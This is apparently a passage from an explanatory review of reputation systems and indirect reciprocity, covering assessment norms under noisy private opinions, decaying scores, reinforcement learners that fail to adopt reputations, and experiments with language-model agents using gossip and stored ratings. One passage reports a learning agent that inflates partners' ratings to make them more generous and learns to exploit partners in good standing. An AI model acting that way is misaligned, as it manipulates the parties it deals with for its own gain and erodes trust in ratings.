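Three cases remain open: a good donor that helps a bad recipient, a bad donor that helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor that refuses to help one. A norm can count each case as good or bad, and the eight possible combinations are the leading eight. The open cases make little difference when everyone cooperates and agrees about who is bad, because bad recipients are then rare. They matter much more when agents disagree.

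### What private opinions do

Disagreements about reputation can spread. Suppose Alice misreads one of Carol's actions and now thinks Carol is bad, while everyone else thinks Carol is good. Alice then refuses to help Carol. Alice thinks she has punished a defector, but the others see her refuse a good agent and conclude that Alice is bad. Anyone who missed the encounter still thinks well of Alice and helps her, which may lower their own standing with the rest.

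*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulated this process for each of the leading eight. Each population had 30 players that followed the norm, 30 that always helped and 30 that never helped. Each player kept its own opinion of every other player. Players not directly involved in an encounter saw it with probability 0.9, and everyone who saw it misread the donor's action 5 per cent of the time.

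In a separate simulation, populations of 50 could copy whichever strategy earned more, with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. Occasionally a player tried one of the three strategies at random. The table shows how each norm settles the three open cases, how its followers rated others in the mixed population, and how much of the time the norm prevailed when players could switch:

| Norm | Good donor helps bad | Bad donor helps bad | Bad donor refuses bad | Fellow followers rated good | Defectors rated good | Share of time |
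|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | 90% | 31% | 0.5% |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | 87% | 31% | 0.1% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | 65% | 42% | 0.5% |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | 86% | 5% | 24% |
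| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Under stern judging, opinions end up about as random as coin tosses. Whether or not a donor helps, an observer approves only if the two share the same opinion of the recipient. Once opinions are random, donors and observers agree half the time, so the new opinions are random too. Under judging, a separate norm, opinions worsen until everyone thinks everyone else is bad. Judging is in use half the time, but its followers never help anyone, so it earns no more than defection does.

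Under the four norms from L3 to L6, a donor with a bad reputation earns a good one by refusing to help a recipient with a bad reputation. Defectors can therefore regain a good reputation by refusing each other. The more defectors there are, the more often they can do this, so cooperation can't get started in a population full of them.

Consistent standing does best, but even its followers cooperate only part of the time. Hilbe and colleagues found that average cooperation rarely exceeded 65 per cent. Even when everyone followed this norm and saw every encounter, cooperation dropped below 70 per cent once players misread more than 5 per cent of actions. The norm recovers from a single disagreement, but slowly, and new errors accumulate in the meantime.

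Consistent standing's high share of the time also depends on how few strategies it competed against. It resisted unconditional helpers and defectors at benefits between 1.5 and 5, but when the researchers added strategies that differed from it in a single entry, one of them could invade in that range. L1 and L7, by contrast, did better when players tried new strategies more often, because both could coexist with unconditional helpers for long periods.

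### How far shared scores help

This breakdown starts when an error makes agents disagree about someone's reputation. Errors alone don't cause it. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, worked out which norms are stable when agents can make mistakes but all use the same public reputations, and the leading eight are among them.

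A shared score prevents that. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that in the model Ohtsuki and Iwasa used, a central authority updates the donor's reputation after each encounter and the whole population adopts the result. If the authority wrongly marks Carol as bad, everyone refuses to help her in the next round, but nobody loses standing for it because everyone sees the same mark. Carol loses one benefit, then regains her good reputation by helping a good recipient when her turn comes.

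Shared scores therefore keep mistakes from spreading but don't remove them. If agents in a system with personal records, such as RAPS, punished one another under a norm like stern judging, the system would be vulnerable to the breakdown that personal scores can cause. Personal scores can avoid this problem if an observer can look up the score the donor acted on.

Finer scores help when private opinions are unavoidable. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* replaces the labels good and bad with a running score from −5 to +5. Each observer adds or subtracts a point after an encounter and compares the total with a threshold, so one misread action rarely changes its view of another player. With these scores, L1, L2 and L7 prevailed more than 80 per cent of the time, and cooperation stayed around 85 per cent even when players misread one action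 in ten. L8 also improved considerably. Simple standing, stern judging and two other norms still lost to defectors, because under these norms defectors can still earn points by refusing to help one another.

Forgiveness is less useful among strangers than between agents that deal with each other repeatedly, where an occasional pardon can end a feud that began with a mistake. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* tests two kinds of forgiveness among strangers. If observers sometimes give a bad donor a good rating, cooperation falls because they now disagree with observers who haven't pardoned that donor. Sometimes helping a bad recipient does less damage. Under the norm L7, cooperation was highest when donors helped about 8 per cent of the recipients they would otherwise have refused, but L7 still prevailed less than 30 per cent of the time.

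### Reputations that wear off

A long record of good behaviour can weaken the incentive to behave well. Economists often treat a reputation as buyers' belief about what kind of seller they face. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) considers a seller who may be committed to good work or may only be after profit. Buyers see only results, which depend on both effort and luck. A patient profit-seeker can gain for a long time by imitating the committed type, but Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson prove that under fairly general conditions this can't go on forever.

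Once buyers are nearly certain that the seller is committed, they blame a bad result on bad luck. Occasional cheating then does almost no harm to the seller's reputation, so the seller cheats. Over time, bad results become more common than a committed seller would produce, and buyers learn that the seller is not committed, which destroys the reputation permanently.

The beta score has a similar weakness. Suppose buyers pay a seller $10 times its score, and the seller saves $1 by doing one job badly. If the seller has ten successes and no failures, the bad job costs it more than $1 over the next two sales. If it has a thousand successes, its score falls by only 0.001, and it needs more than a hundred further sales to lose $1. A seller that plans to leave the market before then, or that discounts the future enough, profits from cheating.

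Limiting the record restores the incentive. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, even a seller with a thousand successes loses more than $1 over the next two sales, because old successes no longer protect it. *Sustainable Reputations with Rating Systems* (Ekmekci, 2011) shows that a similar effect is possible when buyers reason about the seller's type. These buyers see only a current rating, drawn from a limited set, and not the full history. With a suitable rating system, there is an equilibrium in which the seller's reputation stays valuable indefinitely. Hiding information from buyers can therefore make the seller more reliable, but an honest seller also loses more when a sale fails through bad luck.

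### Universal defection remains possible

These conditions determine whether cooperation can last once it exists, but they don't ensure that it starts. If no agent looks at records, a good record brings no benefit, and an agent that helps loses *c*. Universal defection is therefore an equilibrium, meaning no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Zhu and colleagues point out that this is still true when recipients publish reports, and Anastassacos and colleagues point out that it is still true under stern judging.

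Anastassacos and colleagues compare the situation to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag if the other will join in, but a hunter who doubts the other will join should go after the hare. Reputation turns the donation game into a similar choice, in which helping is better if enough others reward it.

For image scoring, "enough" has a definite value. In the simple model of Nowak and Sigmund, discriminators earn more than defectors only if their share of the population exceeds

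*c*(2 − *w*) / (*bwq*)

where *w* is the chance of another round. With a cost of 1, a benefit of 3 and a 90 per cent chance of another round, discriminators need to make up 41 per cent of the population if donors know every record, and 81 per cent if they know half. Raising the benefit to 10 lowers the first figure to 12 per cent. Below the threshold, discriminators lose out to defectors and disappear, even though everyone would be better off if they had won.

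Agents also have to agree on what the scores mean. Without instructions, a population of programs could treat either label, 0 or 1, as the mark of a good partner. A designer can settle this by publishing the norm, and can make records easy to look up, but agents may still ignore the records. In experiments by Anastassacos and colleagues, simple learning agents mostly settled on defection even when a central party enforced stern judging.

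## Why can learned agents not be assumed to behave perfectly?

A programmer who writes an agent's rules by hand can make it follow stern judging every time. A learned agent gets its behaviour from training, and may end up doing something that no theory of reputation recommends. Its partners need to know why, because an occasional slip is worth overlooking but a lasting decline is a reason to leave. If the whole population has learned to defect, leaving doesn't help, because there are no better partners to find.

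### Where the errors come from

Some errors are deliberate, because Q-learning agents, such as those in the partner-selection experiment, sometimes act at random to learn what each action is worth. If an agent does this in 10 per cent of its games and can only cooperate or defect, half of its random choices match what it would have done anyway. An agent that has learned to cooperate therefore still defects in 5 per cent of its games, and its partner can't tell whether a defection was random or intended to exploit it.

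Exploring too little also causes errors. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed learners in a donation game without reputations or later consequences, where defecting always gives a higher payoff. Agents that started with optimistic estimates and rarely explored could cooperate most of the time, because they misjudged what defecting was worth. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, this can happen at exploration rates below 29 per cent. Such an agent would build a good record, but it might stop cooperating as soon as it explored more.

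Agents also make mistakes in situations they rarely met in training. *Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated agents that learned separately what to do for each possible number of cooperators around them. In populations where nearly everyone defected, agents were rarely among cooperators, so their estimates for that case stayed close to their random starting values. By chance, about half of them leaned towards cooperating in that case and half towards defecting.

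A language model may mistake an unfamiliar case for a familiar one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model missed the detail that made the question different, and solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

Language models usually also pick their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed on one try and fail on the next. To measure this, Kelly and colleagues arranged the questions in 136 groups of four close variants and asked each question six times. From the results they calculated how likely a model was to get 16 tries in a row right, four at each variant. The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on single tries but averaged only 86 per cent on this test. The gap widens quickly for weaker models:

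| Model | Single try correct | All 16 tries correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

These figures probably overstate how often models fail at ordinary work, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. People also made mistakes, answering 91 per cent of the original questions correctly without tools.

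If every try had an independent 97 per cent chance of success, a model would succeed on all 16 tries only 61 per cent of the time. The best models did much better than that because their failures clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Asking again may help with a question a model sometimes gets right, but not with one it always gets wrong. Switching to another provider may not help either, since 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant in one group of spatial questions.

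### How much to forgive

Suppose one of Alice's providers succeeds at 95 per cent of its jobs. The chance that it fails at least once in 20 deals is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If Alice permanently drops every provider after its first failure, she will lose almost two-thirds of providers this reliable within 20 deals with each.

More tolerant rules keep more of the good providers, but they also keep poor ones for longer. The table compares providers that succeed 95 per cent of the time with providers that succeed 75 per cent of the time, over 20 deals:

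| Alice drops a provider at its | Good providers dropped | Poor providers kept | Average failures suffered per poor provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | 64% | 0.3% | 1.0 |
| Second failure | 26% | 2% | 2.0 |
| Third failure | 8% | 9% | 2.9 |
| Fourth failure | 2% | 23% | 3.7 |

The best rule for when to drop a provider depends on how hard it is to replace a good one. Suppose there are as many good providers as poor ones, and Alice counts only the failures of the poor ones and the loss of the good ones. If losing a good provider is as bad for her as one failed job, she should drop providers at the first failure. If it is as bad as five failed jobs, waiting for the second or the third failure works about equally well. If it is as bad as 20, she should wait for the fourth.

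The number of failures allowed has to grow with the number of deals. A rule that drops providers at their third failure, however long that takes, will have dropped 88 per cent of good providers after 100 deals. Alice could instead allow two failures in any 20 deals, or use a score with a forgetting factor. But a provider that knows the rule could cheat her twice in every 20 deals and keep her business. Forgiving honest errors always lets some deliberate ones through, so the allowance should be smaller where a single failure does a lot of harm.

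The calculation also treats failures as independent. If they cluster, as they did in the exam, a provider may get a particular task wrong every time. A client that sees several failures at the same task has good reason to take that task to another provider, even if the first provider's overall record is still within the allowance.

Unforgiving rules do even more harm when a single refusal ends cooperation for everyone, as in the proof by Zhu and colleagues for public records. In a population of 20, ten agents give each round. If each slips 5 per cent of the time, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will slip within five rounds and end cooperation for all 20.

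Geng and colleagues compared an unforgiving rule with a forgiving one for two learners that meet repeatedly. Under the unforgiving rule, grim trigger, an agent cooperates until its partner defects, then defects forever. Under win-stay, lose-shift, an agent cooperates if both made the same choice in the last round and defects if their choices differed. If two agents follow this second rule and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperating.

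Agents need more patience to sustain cooperation under a forgiving strategy than under an unforgiving one. An agent that defects on purpose saves *c*. Under win-stay, lose-shift, it then loses one round of mutual cooperation, worth *b* − *c*, before its partner forgives it, so defecting is unprofitable only if the discount factor *γ* is above *c*/(*b* − *c*). Under grim trigger, it loses every later round too, so *γ* needs to be above only *c*/*b*. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 3, the thresholds are one half and one third. In the simulations, learners that started as defectors reliably ended up with win-stay, lose-shift, which tolerated their random exploration better than grim trigger did.

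### A new model under an old name

Tolerance is a mistake when a run of failures means that the agent itself has changed. An operator can retrain or replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name. For example, after Kelly and colleagues wrote their exam questions but before they ran the exam, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers left the old model out of their results. If a client had kept using the old name, any record under that name would have covered both models.

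Even knowing a model's exact version isn't enough to predict how it will behave. With many models, the operator can choose how much the model reasons before answering. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a 35 per cent chance of getting all 16 tries right, compared with 68 per cent at its highest setting. An operator that lowers the setting to save money therefore gives clients a less reliable agent with the same name and record.

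Suppose a provider has done 95 of 100 jobs well when its operator switches to a cheaper model that succeeds 75 per cent of the time. If 15 of the next 20 jobs go well, its beta score falls only from 0.94 to 0.91. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score would fall from about 0.88 to 0.73. A new model can also be more reliable than the old one. Claude Fable 5.1 had a 50 per cent chance of getting all 16 tries right, against 74 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, so a bad record from the older version would understate the newer one's reliability.

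If the record named the model version and its settings, clients could discard evidence about the old model, provided the operator reports them truthfully. Alice can also check by regularly sending the provider 20 test jobs whose answers she knows. If she treats three or more failures as a warning, she will notice a drop in the success rate from 95 to 75 per cent about 91 times in 100, and get a false alarm from an unchanged provider about 8 times in 100. She should use several variants of each job, because a single version would miss many weaknesses. When one of the 12 best models in the exam failed any of a group of four variants, it usually failed only one. These tests are cheap when a job costs a cent, but 20 security audits of code with known flaws would be expensive.

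### When a whole population learns to defect

A reputation system fails worst when learning agents ignore reputations altogether. Anastassacos and colleagues showed in 2021 how easily this can happen. They randomly paired ten Q-learning agents in a game in which each could give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other a larger benefit. A central party judged every action by the stern judging rule, with an error rate of one in a thousand. The two reputation labels had no meaning for the agents at the start. The agents trained for 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters each and acted at random 10 per cent of the time throughout.

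Even if all ten agents had learned the ideal rule, random actions would have limited cooperation to about 90 per cent. Each agent would defect by chance in 5 per cent of its games and lose its good reputation until its next game, so others would refuse to help it. In fact, the agents reached only about 40 per cent when the benefit was ten times the cost. When it was five times the cost, they did hardly any better than under a norm that gave everyone a bad reputation whatever they did. Models of evolution, in which agents copy whoever is doing well, predict about 70 per cent in the same situation.

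Anastassacos and colleagues attribute the agents' defection to how they learn. At first, all the agents behave erratically, so an agent can learn little from early experience about how others will eventually respond to a good reputation. Each agent also evaluates its actions as though the others would never change. Cooperating at that stage is certain to lower an agent's own payoff and brings no dependable reward, so agents learn to defect before reputations have had time to become useful.

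The researchers then replaced some learners with fixed agents that always helped partners with a good reputation and never helped those with a bad one. When the benefit of helping was five times the cost, cooperation rose suddenly once these reciprocators made up 20 per cent of the population. The learners adopted the same rule because a good reputation now had value from the start. The reciprocators also showed them which of the two labels meant "good". The 20 per cent figure also held for larger populations.

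Another remedy changed each agent's reward to a mixture of its actual payoff and the payoff it would have got by playing against a copy of itself. This made cooperation more attractive, because cooperating with a copy earns *b* − *c* while defecting against one earns nothing. With the best mixture, cooperation reached 75 per cent. It went no higher because some agents learned to help partners labelled good while others learned to help those labelled bad. The proportions of the best mixture are unclear, because the paper's formula and text are inconsistent about which of the two payoffs the weight applies to.

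Reciprocators fix this disagreement over labels, which self-play rewards leave unsolved, so a combination of the two needed far fewer reciprocators. But when agents had to assign the reputations as well, even half the population wasn't enough on its own:

| Who assigns reputations | Fixed reciprocators | Self-play rewards | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central party | None | No | Almost no gain from reputations |
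| Central party | 20% | No | Reliably high |
| Central party | None | Yes | Up to 75% |
| Central party | 5% | Yes | At least 90% |
| The agents | None | No | Agents learn to defect |
| The agents | 50% | No | 30% among the learners |
| The agents | 50% | Yes | 80% |

In the last three cases, a randomly chosen third agent judged each encounter. It received no reward for judging well, and while everyone defected, its judgments conveyed little information. In the most successful version, the learners settled on image scoring three-quarters of the time, although theorists prefer stern judging. Image scoring is easier to learn because the judge needs to know only what an agent did. An operator could easily add a few fixed agents to an online market, but supplying half of all participants would be harder.

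### Linking an action to its reward

Other researchers have since found ways for learners to do better. Much of the difficulty is that actions affect rewards indirectly and after a delay. When Alice helps Bob, somebody rates her, the rating influences how later partners treat her, and their treatment changes her payoff. By then, her payoff also reflects many other actions, both hers and everyone else's. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) calls this the influence attribution problem.

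Geng and colleagues proved that the conditions from the previous section also apply to learners. Image scoring can sustain cooperation among agents that always refuse bad recipients if *γq* is greater than *c*/*b*, where *q* is the share of reputations that donors know. The leading eight can sustain cooperation if *γ* is greater than *c*/*b* and agents know nearly every reputation. In simulations where the benefit was five times the cost, learners that began as defectors came to cooperate.

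The set-ups differed in several ways, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the earlier one. Geng and colleagues gradually reduced how often their agents acted at random, from 100 per cent of the time to 1 per cent, while the earlier agents kept doing so 10 per cent of the time. Geng and colleagues also gave future payoffs more weight. In the image-scoring simulation, the 100 agents had to learn only how to treat partners with a good reputation. The largest difference may be that agents in the newer study saw both their own reputation and their partner's. Anastassacos and colleagues say at one point that their agents saw only the partner's, but elsewhere they write as if both were visible. An agent that can't see its own reputation will find it hard to learn that a good one is worth having. No experiment has tested these differences one at a time.

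Random variation can even help learners leave a bad equilibrium. Geng and colleagues showed this in the stag hunt, where agents that learned from small batches of games had noisier estimates of each action's value and switched from defection to cooperation sooner than agents that averaged over large batches. Noise can also push agents back to defection, but with this game's payoffs they spent more time cooperating in the long run.

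Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, simplified learning by having each agent credit the benefit of any help it received to its last action as a donor. They mainly studied unequal treatment, dividing 50 agents into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5. The norm for judging actions could differ within and between groups, and agents could consider group membership when deciding whether to help. Fairness was the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group.

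The first step was to work out which combinations of norms and behaviour were stable. The majority could cooperate without the minority, but if the majority always defected, the minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members. Under some biased norms, majority agents helped one another, so the population looked cooperative on average even though the minority always defected. Other biased norms led to fair cooperation, as long as both parts of the norm resembled stern judging or simple standing.

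Some norms that were fair and cooperative in theory lost one or both qualities when Q-learners had to find the equilibrium themselves, even with a benefit of ten times the cost. Stern judging and its close variants came close to their predicted levels of fairness and cooperation. With a smaller benefit, success depended on how many agents started out helping only those with good reputations, which fits the earlier finding about fixed reciprocators.

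Lin and colleagues address the attribution problem directly. Their learner observes how other agents act and rate one another, and builds a model of each. It then calculates how a small change in its own generosity would alter its rating, how the new rating would alter its partners' generosity, and how much it would gain. It makes the same kind of calculation for the ratings it gives others.

In one test, the learner faced an agent that never gave anything and another that gave more when both parties had good reputations. It earned 99 per cent of what full cooperation would have brought. Four standard or reputation-based learning methods learned to give everyone the same amount, and the two whose behaviour the researchers show in detail gave almost nothing. When no pair met repeatedly, the learner's earnings fell to 79 per cent of the full-cooperation level. It still adjusted its gifts to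 its partner's reputation, but it gave every agent the same rating.

These results concern one learner among partners that never change, so they don't show whether a population of such learners would come to cooperate. The learner also served only its own interests. It raised a partner's rating when that made the partner more generous, and in a prisoner's dilemma against two agents that followed stern judging, it learned to exploit partners in good standing. Better learning removes accidental defection, but it may also lead agents to defect when they profit from it.

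### Changing what agents want

The alternative is to make a good reputation rewarding in itself. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents LR2, a training method that multiplies part of each agent's payoff by its reputation, which runs from 0 to 1. If that part is half, an agent with a reputation of 0 is credited with only half of what it earned. Each agent has one neural network that decides whether to cooperate and another that rates its neighbours. The second network learns to give ratings that lead neighbours to treat the agent better, with a small penalty for disagreeing with other raters.

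Ren and colleagues placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. They compared LR2 with agents that saw ratings but were not rewarded for them, and with agents that saw only their neighbours' past moves:

| Method | Mild dilemma | Harder dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Past moves only | 0% | 0% |
| Ratings as information | 95% | 0% |
| Ratings as information and reward (LR2) | 100% | 98% |

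Information alone was enough for agents to cooperate when the temptation to defect was small. In the harder game, they cooperated only if a bad rating directly reduced their reward. The raters learned to give defectors scores below 0.1, and cooperators formed clusters that defectors had trouble breaking into. Some agreement among raters helped, but when the temptation was strongest, giving agreement as much weight as the raters' own payoffs made cooperation worse.

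LR2 alters agents' payoffs, so it works more like a fine that every agent has agreed to than like an ordinary reputation. A company that trains all the agents in a system can impose this, but competing companies have little reason to accept it for their own agents. LR2 was among the methods that failed in the test by Lin and colleagues, where only one agent used it and its partners followed fixed rules. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid altering payoffs. Their agents learn how to rate and how to act from the game's rewards, although training also pushes their ratings towards the average of their neighbours' ratings. The researchers report that shared rating rules and cooperation emerged together in populations of ten.

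Agents can also enforce cooperation themselves by giving up some of their own reward to reduce a defector's. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* found that punishing one's own partner worked better when combined with reputation and partner selection. Adding punishment by third parties produced the most cooperation in the shortest time. But punishment reduces both agents' rewards, and the population earned more in total when agents punished only their own partners.

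Zhao and colleagues used reputation to change whose payoffs an agent cares about. Their 10,000 Q-learners also played a prisoner's dilemma on a grid. An agent whose neighbours had bad reputations tried to maximise its own payoff, and the better their reputations were, the more weight it gave to the neighbourhood's average. In this game, a defector gains an extra amount *t* whether or not its partner cooperates. By the researchers' approximate calculation, cooperating becomes worthwhile when the neighbours' average reputation, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above

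4*t* / (1 + 5*t*)

With a *t* of 0.3, this is 0.48. The agents here are no longer purely selfish, so the result is weak evidence about competitors that care only about their own profit.

Populations cooperated fully up to a *t* of about 0.42, and a little above that they switched abruptly to full defection. Near the switch, the outcome depended on chance. At 0.47, some populations ended with no cooperation and others with the same settings ended with about 80 per cent. Defectors gained ground at first in both cases. In one run, a cluster of cooperators survived and eventually took over most of the grid. This took more than ten million rounds, so a designer who had stopped the simulation early would have concluded that reputation didn't work.

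## Do agents built on language models respond to reputation?

A reinforcement learner has to discover by trial and error that a good reputation is worth having, whereas a language model can infer before its first game that cheating may put off future partners, because its training data includes text about reviews and gossip. Three studies from 2026 reached very different results on whether language models act on this. In one, agents with a reputation system cooperated at least 85 per cent of the time. In another, seeing partners' past moves brought agents only about a third of the possible gain from cooperating.

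*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes a similar, earlier experiment. Each agent started with 10 units. In every round, a donor saw information about a recipient's reputation and decided how much to give, and the recipient got twice that amount. The higher-scoring half survived to the next game, and later generations received strategies from earlier ones.

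*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that each of these populations ran on a single model and that agents saw only the latest round of anyone's history. Zhu and colleagues object that the game had a fixed end, so self-interested agents had no reason to give. If agents gave anyway, it may have been out of habit and not because of reputation.

### Behaviour without a reputation system

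Most newer models defect when nothing rewards cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points in four games. When the models played each game only once, all but GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest of them, cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

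Zhu and colleagues saw much the same when they turned off the gossip in ALIGN, a gossip system they built. The four models they class as reasoning models never cooperated. Two of the four chat models, which answer without long reasoning, sometimes did.

One of those two was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and its results varied greatly with the set-up. It cooperated 91 per cent of the time in a prisoner's dilemma without gossip. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a prisoner's dilemma without reputations on the same model and found 9 per cent cooperation.

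Timing probably explains part of the gap. Each agent in the first experiment played only four games, while the 9 per cent comes from the last five rounds of a longer run, after cooperation had broken down. The temptation to defect also differed. In the first experiment, defecting against a cooperator gained 1 point, and mutual cooperation was worth 4 points more than mutual defection. In the second, both figures were 2 points.

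### Written opinions and a choice of partners

Ren and colleagues' RepuNet system gives each agent its own entries about the others. Alice's entry on James contains his name, the setting, his role in it, a score from −1 to 1 and a written opinion, such as that he is "too self-centered". Alice also keeps an entry on herself, which describes how she thinks others see her.

After each meeting, Alice's language model reads her old entry on James and an account of what he just did, then writes a new entry, updating the score without a formula. The entry has no field for the number of meetings it is based on, so a score of 0.8 may come from one meeting or fifty.

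Alice can also gossip about James if she is satisfied or dissatisfied with how he behaved, and the listener's model revises its entry on him. Finally, she keeps a list of agents she is willing to deal with again, and after each meeting with James she decides whether he belongs on it. Gossip can persuade her to drop someone from the list, but she can't add an agent she has never met.

Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet on 20 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini. Prompts made some agents care about the group and others care mainly about themselves. The agents started with no ties and met partners either at random or by choice. They played the prisoner's dilemma and also faced two less abstract situations. In one, they decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, and could change their minds every five rounds of conversation. In the other, a trustee proposed how to split the returns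 on an investment. If the investor accepted, the investor's money doubled, and the trustee could then keep or break the agreement.

The researchers ran each scenario five times and then removed parts of the system. The table shows cooperation in the last five rounds:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
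| Gossip, but no stored reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The paper's text reports cooperation below 20 per cent both for agents with gossip but no stored reputations and for agents without any part of the system. Its table supports this only for the second group. The agents with gossip alone averaged above 20 per cent, although their results varied widely, with margins of 21 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and 34 in the investment scenario.

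Gossip added only 2 to 4 points once agents had stored reputations. This may be because the agents rarely criticised anyone, so their gossip gave few warnings. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90 per cent of gossip was positive, and agents with good reputations came up most often. People, by contrast, tend to gossip about bad behaviour.

The stored reputations made the largest difference. Agents used them to decide how to treat partners and which ones to keep. The reputations also gave each agent a description of itself, which Ren and colleagues hoped would encourage it to live up to a good name. The researchers removed all of this together, so agents may have cooperated to avoid losing partners, or simply because their own notes described them as cooperative.

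### Public gossip

ALIGN uses public messages instead of scores. In its main test, nine agents play a donation game in which a donor who gives loses 1 and the recipient gains 5. Agents don't choose their partners. Each pair meets exactly once, over 36 rounds, and each agent is the donor four times and the recipient four times. Only the recipient sees what the donor did, and then writes a public message about it in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Before acting, every donor can read all earlier messages.

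Zhu and colleagues told the agents that they were self-interested, far-sighted and rational. They ran the game on eight models, with and without gossip, and also in two versions where theory predicts that gossip can't sustain cooperation. In one of these, the agents knew when the game would end. In the other, the discount factor was 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.2 for these costs and benefits. In the other games it was 0.99. The table shows how often donors gave:

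| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known end | Gossip, discount factor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chat models* | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| *Reasoning models* | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
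| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |

Gossip raised cooperation in all eight models, from an average of 6 per cent to 86. When cooperating could benefit an agent, the chat and reasoning models cooperated about equally often, averaging 87 and 85 per cent. When it couldn't, the chat models cooperated more often. When the game had a known end, they still gave 38 per cent of the time on average, compared with less than 1 per cent for the reasoning models. With a discount factor of 0.1, the averages were 50 and 14 per cent.

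DeepSeek-V3.1 allows the cleanest comparison because it was tested with reasoning both on and off. Switching reasoning on raised cooperation slightly where cooperation was advantageous and eliminated it at the low discount factor. GPT-4o mini gave almost every time when there was gossip, even when giving was certain to leave it worse off, so its behaviour is poor evidence that reputation works.

Results for Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite varied so much between runs that some runs must have ended with nearly all agents giving and others with nearly all refusing. This fits the theory, in which universal cooperation and universal defection are both stable. Gossip made widespread cooperation possible for these models, but whether a run reached it seems to have depended on chance.

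In a prisoner's dilemma with gossip, cooperation averaged 65 per cent, ranging from 17 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick to 100 per cent for DeepSeek's reasoning mode. Without gossip, it averaged 12 per cent, and GPT-4o mini accounted for nearly all of that cooperation.

Zhu and colleagues also set up a market with six sellers and six buyers. A seller could save 1 by delivering low quality. A buyer who trusted a seller could pay 3 for a customised product, which was a good deal only if the quality was high. The safer option was a standard product for 1. Buyers chose their sellers and posted public reviews.

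With DeepSeek's reasoning mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11 to 99 per cent and the share of customised purchases from 8 to 95 per cent. GPT-4o mini hardly reacted to reviews. Its sellers delivered high quality only 13 per cent of the time, although the model had been generous in the donation game. With Kimi-K2, 99 per cent of products were of high quality, but only 38 per cent of purchases were customised. Its sellers earned less on average than they had without reviews, because they paid for high quality but buyers often didn't trust them enough to order customised products.

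### Defectors and false messages

In a further test, Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to give and never wrote messages. The others gave it less and less as complaints about it built up. Its silence may have contributed to this decline, because its donors got no public praise in return.

The reasoning models were also more critical. In the donation game, they mostly criticised donors who refused to give, while the chat models mostly wrote neutral comments. The gap was much smaller in the prisoner's dilemma, where 43 per cent of the reasoning models' messages about defectors were negative, compared with 38 per cent for the chat models.

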